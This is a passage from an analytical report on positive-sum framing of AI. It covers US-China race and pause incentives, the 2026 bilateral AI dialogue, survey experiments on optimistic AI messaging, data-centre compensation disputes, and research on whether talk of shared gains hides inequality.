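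A promise to share the gains therefore helps more than a promise that the gains will be large. But a state that had just won a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

In the model, the same fear can also restrain one state but not the other. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If it pauses while its rival races, it still has a 62% chance, so it should pause whenever *C* is above about 1.4. The trailing state should keep racing unless *C* is above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between "Subversion". In that range, only the leader would slow down, even if both governments agreed completely about the danger.

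These numbers illustrate the incentives and aren't estimates for real countries. In the model, the states choose only once, and a pause eliminates the risk. Either state can still win after a pause, so the model fits slow and careful development better than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see *C* as rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government is concerned enough to pause. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited.

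### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of an American lead worry most about the United States stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a good objection to a unilateral pause, but a weaker one to an agreement that each side could verify.

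A lead could also make it easier for a state to be careful. In Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all example, an evenly matched state will pause alone only if *C* is above 8.9, while the strong leader will do so if *C* is above 1.4. The leader can slow down without trusting its rival because it will probably win anyway.

Bessent has given two further reasons. In May, he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of it (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In November, he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

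Katzke and Futerman reply that a large lead in a race for ASI would be dangerous in itself, because a rival with no hope of winning has the most reason to attack. A rival that thinks it can still win may not attack, but then the race is too close for the leader to spend time on safety. They also quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei said he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials who read this could reasonably see an American project as a threat, even if it also promised them benefits.

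The lead may not last, either. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures don't establish how large the gap is now, but they suggest that a government shouldn't count on keeping its lead.

The best argument for having a lead in AI is that it gives the leader extra time, but this makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time to work on safety. Abiri argues that officials and companies instead use the race as a reason to remove safeguards. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. If fear of a rival persuades the leader not to slow down at all, the lead no longer provides extra time for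 safety work.

### How Americans reacted to the appeals

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several of these messages on Americans in a survey published in 2019, which they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. Some then read one of three short news articles:

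- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

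Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with the first statement by 27%. Otherwise, the articles did little to change people's preferences. The warning made people less keen on an arms race but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The article about staying ahead had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was under way.

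The Hawking article contained the same warning about war as the Musk article, so comparing them doesn't show that shared danger persuades people and shared benefit doesn't. The appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the warning, or they may have reacted differently to the two men. A cleaner test would have one speaker tell one group only about the benefits and another group only about the dangers.

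The survey also suggests why general goodwill may not reduce support for racing. On average, respondents weakly supported both more military investment and cooperation, and the correlation between their two answers was only −0.05. Many did not see the two as alternatives, and 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment. Those who read the Musk article were more likely to think that the country had to choose. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that a campaign against an arms race has to explain this trade-off. A message that everyone can prosper from AI does not explain it, so people can agree with the message and still support an arms build-up.

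Many respondents may have wanted more investment because they didn't think their country was ahead. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate one country's AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46% rated its research above average or best in the world, and 52% of those asked about China said the same of Chinese research.

The survey is several years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. In more recent polling that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published these results in October 2025. Someone who holds this view could still want the United States to develop it first if China refused to wait.

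### What the two governments agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, direct talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI safety had been frozen for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington made no matching announcement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Bessent describing something narrower, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

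In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside trade, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

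The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Trump was vaguer, saying that some limits, at least minimal ones, would be positive but that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a continuing disagreement over international rules.

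By early December, the two governments had a forum for talks, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a principle about military decisions. They had not announced any inspections or any limit on how fast either country develops AI.

The United States and China also continued to compete. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

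### Did the language make a difference?

Supporters of cooperative language could credit it with the dialogue, while a sceptic could point out that it didn't stop the new chip restrictions. The order of events can't settle the matter, because leaders may speak warmly as a result of a deal their officials have already made.

Other events could also explain both the friendly language and the deals. The May talks took place while Anthropic's Mythos model was exposing serious weaknesses in software and banks were hurrying to make repairs. The September agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people for stricter AI regulation. The two governments were also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, which gave both a reason to sound friendly. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the friendly language, including whether the chip restrictions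 would have been harsher.

Comparing issues is more informative. In the same week and in the same friendly tone, the same two presidents endorsed human control of military AI but remained divided over chips. The stakes can explain these different outcomes in a way that tone can't. A war started by mistake would hurt both countries, while better chips would mainly help China catch up. This suggests that friendly language wasn't enough where one side's gain threatened the other's lead, though it may still have had some effect on either issue.

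The two governments' language also didn't match their conduct very closely. American officials kept talking about supremacy but still agreed to the dialogue, while China talked about common well-being and built up its own chip industry. That doesn't necessarily make China's talk insincere, since American restrictions give it a good reason to avoid relying on American chips.

### A bid for advantage or a way to start talking

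A rival that calls for cooperation may be hoping that the other side will slow down. Bessent may have meant this when he said that Beijing wants guardrails because America is ahead. Roussel and colleagues' model gives the suspicion some support, because in it a state that is behind can gain from its rival's restraint and still prefer to race. Xi could be calling for safeguards because he wants both countries to be careful, or because he wants time to catch up.

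China has similar grounds for suspicion. The American officials who propose shared safety practices also say that the United States must stay ahead, and they restrict the chips China would need to overtake it. Chinese officials could see safety rules that left the current ranking in place as another way to protect the American lead. Asia Society lists intent, verification and relative advantage among the concerns that could undermine the talks. Semafor reports that even some American supporters of a channel are wary of trusting China, while others think a dialogue could backfire, and that the disagreement doesn't divide neatly along party lines.

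Cooperative language can't resolve these suspicions, because sincere and insincere governments have the same reason to use it. It may still make talks easier to start. In September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Agreeing to talk about "risks and benefits" committed neither government to a view of which mattered more, and each could keep its own name for the technology. Bessent could defend the military agreement at home by saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

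This is an advantage if the alternative is no contact, since two governments can use an incident channel even if each still suspects the other's motives. But American officials didn't have to stop talking about winning for the dialogue to begin. A specific danger that both sides recognised, such as criminals obtaining powerful models, seems to have been enough to start it.

To show that it wants more than a pause by its rival, a government would have to offer something that a bluffer would be reluctant to give. For example, China could let foreign inspectors into its own largest data centres, and the United States could offer to ease some chip restrictions in return for verified limits on how China uses the chips. Even an agreed definition of a "major" military action would give each side a standard for judging the other's conduct. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the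 G20 summit in Miami.

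## Does a promise of shared gains reduce public opposition to AI?

Governments and AI companies also promise shared gains to the public, whose consent they need for laws, permits and building sites. In survey experiments, an optimistic message slightly reduces people's support for government intervention in AI, at least for a short time. Data centre developers have also offered residents money, but many residents have still said no.

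### What an optimistic speech changes

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read one of three short statements by an invented politician, and 3,304 read nothing. The optimistic politician said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

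They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic petition on Change.org. Among those who had read nothing, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The table shows how the other groups differed from this group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
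|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement changed demand for intervention more than twice as much as the optimistic one. The optimistic statement's effect came mainly from the United States, where demand fell by 5.7 points. Demand fell by 2.4 points in Germany and rose by 0.4 in Italy, but neither change was statistically significant. In a simpler test that didn't adjust for participants' age, occupation and other characteristics, the overall drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. But the effects roughly doubled when the researchers left out people who had made several mistakes about the statement, so attentive readers may respond more strongly.

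People can want politicians to intervene without opposing AI, because intervention can include subsidies. The optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points and slightly raised support for redistribution, such as a universal income. It didn't significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so if they became less worried, it was probably about the economy as a whole.

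Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or their support for any policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of two or three points, so the follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect of the optimistic statement. It was much more likely to detect the pessimistic statement's larger effect, but there was no sign of that either.

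### Why fewer signatures need not mean less disagreement

Both the optimistic and the balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition. But people who read the balanced statement wanted intervention more than those who read nothing, so a government that counted petitions would wrongly conclude that they had become more content with the way things were. They may have thought that a politician was already dealing with the problem, or found the question too uncertain to take a public position on.

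The optimistic statement seems to have persuaded some people and discouraged others from taking part. The drop in support for intervention came from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs before they read it, while the drop in willingness to sign came from people who had started without a clear opinion. Research on relations between unequal groups has also found that stressing harmony can make the weaker group less inclined to press for change.

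About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% went on to sign on the website, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement those people had read. The experiment is therefore evidence about what people say they will do, but only weak evidence about whether they will protest.

### Good news about one benefit

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about a more specific benefit on 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that using AI for every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. A control group read nothing.

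Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

Their views on regulation moved much less. On the same kind of scale, the control group's support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7. The positive text lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the negative text raised it by 5.4 points, which was significant. Readers of the positive text still averaged about 37, well on the side of stricter rules. A person can believe that AI will save energy in buildings and still want limits on what data centres consume.

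The positive text had a larger effect on support for the technology it described. Support for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI rose by 15.4 points. But participants did not become significantly more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives, their work or humanity. The negative text made them more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the difference may be because the positive text was mostly about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

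The texts also contained facts that many participants probably hadn't known, so the experiment tests new information at least as much as framing. The texts attributed these facts to either a scientist or a news article, and the choice of source made almost no difference. Participants might have been more sceptical if the same facts had come from an AI company.

### How much opposition remains

Shifts of this size are small compared with the opposition to AI that polls find in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people in late September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

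*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples and asked different questions. In all five, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Public promises about AI's benefits haven't prevented this shift, although opinion might have worsened faster without them.

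Many people who dislike the direction of AI also expect it to bring benefits. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes both attitudes. These people's doubts may be about who will receive the gains. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a poll in which most Americans did not believe that everyone would benefit.

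The United States is unusual in this respect. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Optimistic messages could work differently in those countries because they would confirm what more people there already feel.

### What data-centre developers have offered

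Disputes over data centres show how people respond when companies offer them something instead of only describing a better future. The drawbacks of a data centre are local and fairly easy to name, while most of the benefits of AI go to people elsewhere.

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add just $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A binding guarantee that bills won't rise should therefore prevent a large loss of support. But on these figures it would only bring support back to 37%, because it removes a cost without adding a benefit.

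Local tax revenue is a more traditional offer. *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance* (Skibell, 2026) describes Project Delta, a data centre planned for 1,845 acres near Walnut Cove, North Carolina. Opposition in the strongly Republican county stalled the project despite the promised revenue. The area was once home to the Saura people and has a rich archaeological history. More county revenue would not restore the land for residents who want it preserved for that reason.

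The developer NorthPoint made a more direct offer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where it wants to build up to 15 data-centre buildings. The township had rejected the project on zoning grounds and temporarily banned new data centres, and NorthPoint had challenged the decision in court. In June 2026, the company announced a $165 million package, according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* (2026). TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) reports that about 4,500 households would each get $10,000 if the first building won approval. The other $120 million would pay for the police and other community needs over 15 years.

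The median household in Hazle earns about $60,000 a year, so the payment is worth two months' income. Some residents were interested, but many called it a bribe. They worried about noise, water, pollution and the value of their homes, and some disliked AI itself. If a house worth $200,000 loses more than 5% of its value, the owner is worse off even after the payment. Some residents suspected that the company and local officials were hiding details of the project. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro banned confidentiality agreements between developers and local governments.

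Equal payments can also undercompensate the people who live closest to the site. Suppose a data centre costs each of 100 nearby households $40,000 and each of 900 more distant ones $2,000, for a total loss of $5.8 million. If the developer pays all 1,000 households $10,000, it spends $10 million, but the nearby households are still $30,000 worse off, while the others gain $8,000 each. The developer has spent more than enough to compensate everyone without producing a Pareto improvement. The distant households could also outvote the nearby ones in a local vote. Ed Parks, who lives next to the Hazle site, told reporters that NorthPoint was trying to "drive a wedge" between people like him and those a few miles away.

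### Would more money help?

In October 2026, Donald Trump urged companies to make data centres popular by paying nearby residents a "dividend". Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports a poll from the same month that asked 2,500 registered voters what single cash payment they would accept in return for a data centre near their home. A majority said that no amount would be enough. Among the rest, the median was about $10,000, the sum NorthPoint offered, so roughly a quarter of all voters would accept an offer of that size.

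People may overstate their resistance in a poll, because refusing imaginary money costs them nothing and sounds principled. Some may also have been bargaining, perhaps including those who asked for $999,999, the highest figure the poll allowed. But voters were just as unwelcoming in real ballots the following month. *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) reports that data centres won only one of more than 40 local votes. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Such votes usually take place where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally.

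The poll shows that many people would refuse payment, but this doesn't establish Heatmap's claim that Trump's dividend appears to have backfired. To show that the offer increased opposition, pollsters would have had to ask a similar group about a data centre without mentioning money. In Hazle, too, the township rejected the project before NorthPoint offered anything, so the money failed to end opposition that already existed.

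Another approach is a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises a community things like local jobs, money for public services or limits on noise, usually in return for its support. In Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026), Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute discusses how communities use these agreements with data-centre developers. Unlike a cheque to every household, an agreement lets residents negotiate over the harm itself, for instance by insisting on quieter cooling equipment, and go to court if the developer breaks its promises. *Voters’ data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the November votes could push local officials to demand more from developers on infrastructure, utilities and effects on the community.

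It is hard to tell whether binding agreements reduce resistance. Developers have most reason to offer them where opposition is already strong, as NorthPoint's package illustrates, so projects with generous terms could face more protest than others even if the terms help. A fair comparison would look at projects of similar size and similar initial opposition, and check whether those with enforceable promises were more likely to win approval. Researchers would also need to ask residents what they thought of the result, because a developer can win approval in court without satisfying them.

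### When payment lowers acceptance

The best-known evidence that payment can backfire comes from Switzerland. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, describes a survey in a community where the authorities were considering building a nuclear waste facility. About 51% of residents said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that every resident would receive a yearly payment, acceptance fell to about 25%, and raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind.

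They argue that many residents had been willing to accept the store out of civic duty, because the waste already existed and had to go somewhere. Once the authorities offered money, residents no longer saw themselves as doing something for their country, and judged the proposal as a deal. Economists call this effect "motivation crowding out."

Suppose living near the store costs a resident the equivalent of $8,000 a year, and the satisfaction of doing her duty is worth $10,000 to her. She accepts the store without payment. If she is then offered $5,000 and no longer feels that she is doing her duty, she refuses because the offer doesn't cover the $8,000. In this simple version, she would accept a payment above $8,000. Higher offers didn't win residents back in Switzerland, so some may have objected to selling their consent at any price.

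A payment could also lower acceptance by making people think the store must be dangerous. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little evidence of this among the residents. In Hazle, suspicion seems to matter more. Herzlich (2026) reported in *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built* that Ed Negra, a retired homeowner, said the offer "works the opposite way" because it made people wonder if the company was trying to bribe them.

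Crowding out is probably a weaker explanation for data centres. Money can only crowd out a sense of duty that people already have, and few Americans are likely to feel a duty to host a private company's computers. If so, offering money is less risky for developers than it was for the Swiss authorities, but developers also start with less goodwill.

Compensation has worked for some other unpopular facilities. Howard Kunreuther and Doug Easterling, in *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities* (1996), concluded that it could help developers find sites for facilities such as landfills if residents were first satisfied that the facilities were safe. Compensation was much less effective for nuclear waste. This suggests that data centre developers should settle questions about water, noise and electricity bills before they mention money. Data centres are much less dangerous than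 nuclear waste, so compensation has a better chance of working for them once residents trust the answers.

### Sharing AI income nationally

Some proposals would share the income from AI with a whole country instead of the people near one building. The usual model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's income from oil and other minerals and pays residents a yearly dividend. Sam Altman proposed a version for the whole United States in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value, landowners would pay a tax on their land at the same rate, and every adult citizen would receive a distribution. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large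 profits.

A national dividend is less like a bribe than NorthPoint's offer is, because nobody has to approve a building to receive it. Unlike a speech about prosperity, it also gives people a direct stake in AI's success. But it does little for people with unusually large losses. If a fund paid everyone $1,000 a year, a household that had lost $40,000 would need 40 years to recover it, and a worker who had lost a well-paid job might never recover the lost income.

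People also have to believe the payments will continue. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend roughly in half to save money during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. AI's owners or a future government could cut an AI dividend too, particularly if the public had lost the power to object. The promise would be more credible if citizens were given shares of their own, because a government would find shares harder to take back than a yearly payment.

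Neither Battiston's experiment nor Brodeur's offered participants a share in anything, so neither tested whether a fund would change attitudes to AI. The closest supporting evidence is Brown and colleagues' research on inequality, in which people seemed more reassured by a guarantee of their own access to a resource than by a claim that there was plenty. A direct test would describe the same economic growth to everyone, but promise some participants a general rise in prosperity and others a specific yearly payment. Only some of the second group would be told that the law guaranteed the payment.

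A test of whether promising shared gains reduces opposition to AI should measure attitudes to income and to safety separately. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A dividend could replace some of a worker's lost wages, but it would not give her more control over AI.

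## When does talk of mutual gain hide who loses?

A promise of shared gains can make people protest less without giving them anything, and an optimistic statement about AI made people less willing to sign petitions. Some psychologists think this often happens when a strong group talks to a weak one about what they have in common. They argue that such talk distracts from unequal shares, so the weaker side expects fair treatment and presses less hard for it, and the stronger side then treats it unfairly. In the earlier example where A ends up with 45 and B with 105, A would stop asking for the 5 it had lost because it trusted B to make up the loss, and B would keep the money.

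Talk of mutual gain can hide who loses even when the speaker doesn't intend it to. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues argue in *Included but invisible?* that stressing what groups share can hold back efforts against inequality, either unintentionally or strategically. A chief executive who sincerely believes AI will benefit everyone could have the same effect on an audience as one who is trying to distract it.

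*Beyond prejudice* (Dixon, Levine and colleagues) describes a thought experiment by the sociologist Mary Jackman that explains why a dominant group might prefer friendliness to hostility. In the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's summer camp studies, groups of boys competed for scarce resources and soon became hostile. Jackman asks what would have happened if one group had dominated the other for years and relied on it for a steady supply of benefits. Open contempt would have put that supply at risk, so she expects the dominant boys would have praised and rewarded the others for keeping to their role. She calls this kind of control a "velvet glove".

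### Who got the ten credits

In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested the argument with students. They formed two groups of three and told one group that it would later divide ten course credits between the two groups. Before that, the groups met, and the researchers asked some students to discuss what the groups had in common and others to discuss how the groups differed, including in power.

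Weaker groups that had discussed what they had in common with a stronger group liked that group more, paid less attention to the inequality and expected it to divide credits more fairly. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Irony of Harmony*, a summary for general readers, reports that the stronger groups then favoured themselves when dividing the credits, whether or not they had discussed commonalities.

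In *Social Harmony versus Social Change?*, a talk about this and related research, Dovidio (2010) gave figures for the weaker groups. Discussing commonalities rather than differences raised their expectations of generous treatment by 0.67 on the researchers' measure, raised their liking for the stronger group by 0.76, and lowered their attention to inequality by 0.87. Each extra point of liking went with 0.67 more in expectations, and each point less of attention to inequality went with 0.21 more. Multiplying these figures gives 0.76 × 0.67 ≈ 0.51 for liking and 0.87 × 0.21 ≈ 0.18 for attention, which together account for the whole increase in expectations.

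By this calculation, about three quarters of the false hope came from warmer feelings and a quarter from overlooking the inequality. The split is rough because the researchers controlled what people talked about but not how much they liked each other. Still, it suggests that reminding people of the unequal shares might not be enough to correct their expectations if they have also come to trust the other side.

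The experiment supports only part of the charge. The weaker groups had no way to press for more credits, so the experiment couldn't show whether discussing commonalities would have made them press less, or whether they would have lost anything as a result. The total was also fixed at ten credits, which made the division zero-sum. Finally, discussing what two groups have in common differs from positive-sum framing, since describing a future as positive-sum means saying that everyone can gain.

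Saguy and colleagues looked for the missing step, weaker pressure for change, in a survey of Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer to Arabs, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. Dovidio also presented a survey of Muslims in India that examined contact and willingness to take collective action. The links in both surveys were modest, with no coefficient larger than 0.39, and neither survey could show what caused what. For example, people who want radical change may make fewer friends in the dominant group.

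Powerful groups also seem to prefer talking about what they have in common with weaker ones. *Cooperation and Conflict within Groups* (Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel, 2009) describes an earlier experiment in which one group again controlled the credits. Its members wanted to talk about commonalities more than about the difference in power, while the weaker group wanted to talk about both equally. The researchers found a similar pattern among Israeli Jews when they compared Ashkenazim, who have higher status on average, with Mizrahim. This gives a weaker party some reason to be suspicious when a powerful company wants to talk only about common interests.

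### What larger samples found

*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. It tested whether people who had more contact with an advantaged group saw less injustice, took or intended to take less collective action, and were less supportive of policies that would help their own group.

| Outcome | Contact (all studies) | Positive contact, allowing for negative contact | Negative contact, allowing for positive contact |
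|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −.07 | −.05 | .14 |
| Collective action | −.06 | .00 | .11 |
| Support for policies | −.07 | .03 | .04 |

The correlations in the first column are in the direction the critics predicted, but they are tiny. A correlation of −.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the differences between people. For collective action, the true average could be zero. Reimer and Sengupta also estimate that 25% to 36% of studies would find the opposite relationship, depending on the outcome.

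The other two columns come from the smaller set of studies that asked about both good and bad experiences. People who have many friendly meetings with an advantaged group tend to have fewer hostile ones. So if insults and mistreatment drive people to protest, those with many friends in the advantaged group will protest less even if friendship itself has no effect. Once Reimer and Sengupta accounted for bad experiences, positive contact no longer had a clear association with any of the three outcomes. The remaining −.05 for perceived injustice could be a real but very small effect.

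Critics can fairly reply that many of the studies measured contact crudely, for instance by the make-up of a neighbourhood. Among adults who reported direct and pleasant contact, the correlation with perceived injustice was stronger, at −.13. But 126 of the 140 samples were surveyed only once, so even this figure doesn't show that contact changed anyone's mind.

The meta-analysis weakens the evidence from the surveys of Israeli Arabs and Indian Muslims more than the evidence from the experiment with credits. Most of the surveys compared people who had more contact with people who had less. In the credits experiment, Saguy and colleagues arranged a meeting for everyone and varied only the topic, which is closer to a test of framing.

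Contact may also change what the stronger side is willing to give. UMass Amherst's *Effects of Contact Between Minority and Majority Groups May Be More Complex* describes a survey of 12,997 people in 69 countries, led by Tabea Hässler and published in 2020. People with more contact were generally less supportive of social change if they belonged to a disadvantaged group, as the critics would expect, but more supportive if they belonged to an advantaged one. In both kinds of group, people with more contact were more willing to work together for equality.

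If advantaged people act on these views, the weaker side could gain more from their support than it loses by protesting less. But people who support equality in a questionnaire don't have to give anything up, whereas the students who divided the credits did. That experiment also involved only one short conversation, which may change people less than a friendship lasting years.

None of this research measures positive-sum framing directly. Friendship between groups and talk of shared prosperity can each occur without the other. Warmer feelings seem to explain most of the effect in the credits experiment, and a corporate announcement is unlikely to produce much warmth. The research makes it plausible that talk of mutual gain could weaken people's demands, but it doesn't estimate how much this happens with AI.

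### Complaints from practice

The law professor James White made a different complaint in his 1984 review of Fisher and Ury's *Getting to YES*. He agreed that many negotiators are bad at finding mutual gains, but he thought Fisher and Ury had almost ignored the part of bargaining in which one side gains at the other's expense, which he considered the hardest part of nearly every negotiation. When an accident victim settles with an insurer, for example, most of the talk is about a single sum, and every extra dollar for the victim comes from the insurer. A victim who has learned only to look for mutual gains may be badly prepared for an insurer who is trying to keep that sum low.

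Fisher replied that White was more concerned with how the world is, while he himself was concerned with what intelligent people ought to do. This is a reasonable defence of the book as advice, but it doesn't help someone whose opponent ignores the advice. It also doesn't settle which point on the Pareto frontier to choose.

The anthropologist Laura Nader goes further and treats harmony as a means of control. She studied a Zapotec village in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, where people valued compromise and thought conflict was bad in itself. In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), she traced this outlook partly to Spanish missionaries and colonial rule. She later argued that something similar happened in the United States from the 1970s, when judges and lawyers promoted mediation as an alternative to lawsuits. In her view, mediation turned complaints about civil rights, dangerous products and pollution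 into communication problems. A private settlement may calm the two parties without establishing who was right or setting a rule that protects anyone else.

Weaker groups can also use the language of harmony to protect themselves. The villagers Nader studied used their reputation for harmony to keep the Mexican state out of their affairs. Mediation can also be faster and cheaper than going to court, which matters most to people with little money. Nader's history is good evidence that powerful people can use harmony to avoid hard questions, but we can't tell from it how often they do.

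In *The dangers of prejudice reduction interventions*, Maoz (2012) also argues that meetings aimed at reconciliation can dampen political change, drawing on organised meetings between Jews and Arabs in Israel. Dovidio and colleagues warn that people sometimes achieve cooperation by silencing the weaker side, and cite the American civil rights movement as a conflict that benefited society as a whole.

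Conservation researchers have come closest to counting how often win-win claims prove true. In 2011, Thomas McShane and colleagues argued that projects that both protect wildlife and improve people's lives are hard to achieve, and that trade-offs are the norm. They thought conservationists should state the losses openly so that people could negotiate over them. Hiding the losses, they argued, leads to disappointment and unresolved conflict.

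Caroline Howe and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by reviewing research on how people benefit from nature. From 92 reports, they collected 231 cases in which serving one need had helped or harmed another. Trade-offs were almost three times as common as win-wins. They were more likely when someone had a private interest in the resource, when people were taking something from nature (such as food, timber or water), and when at least one of the parties was local.

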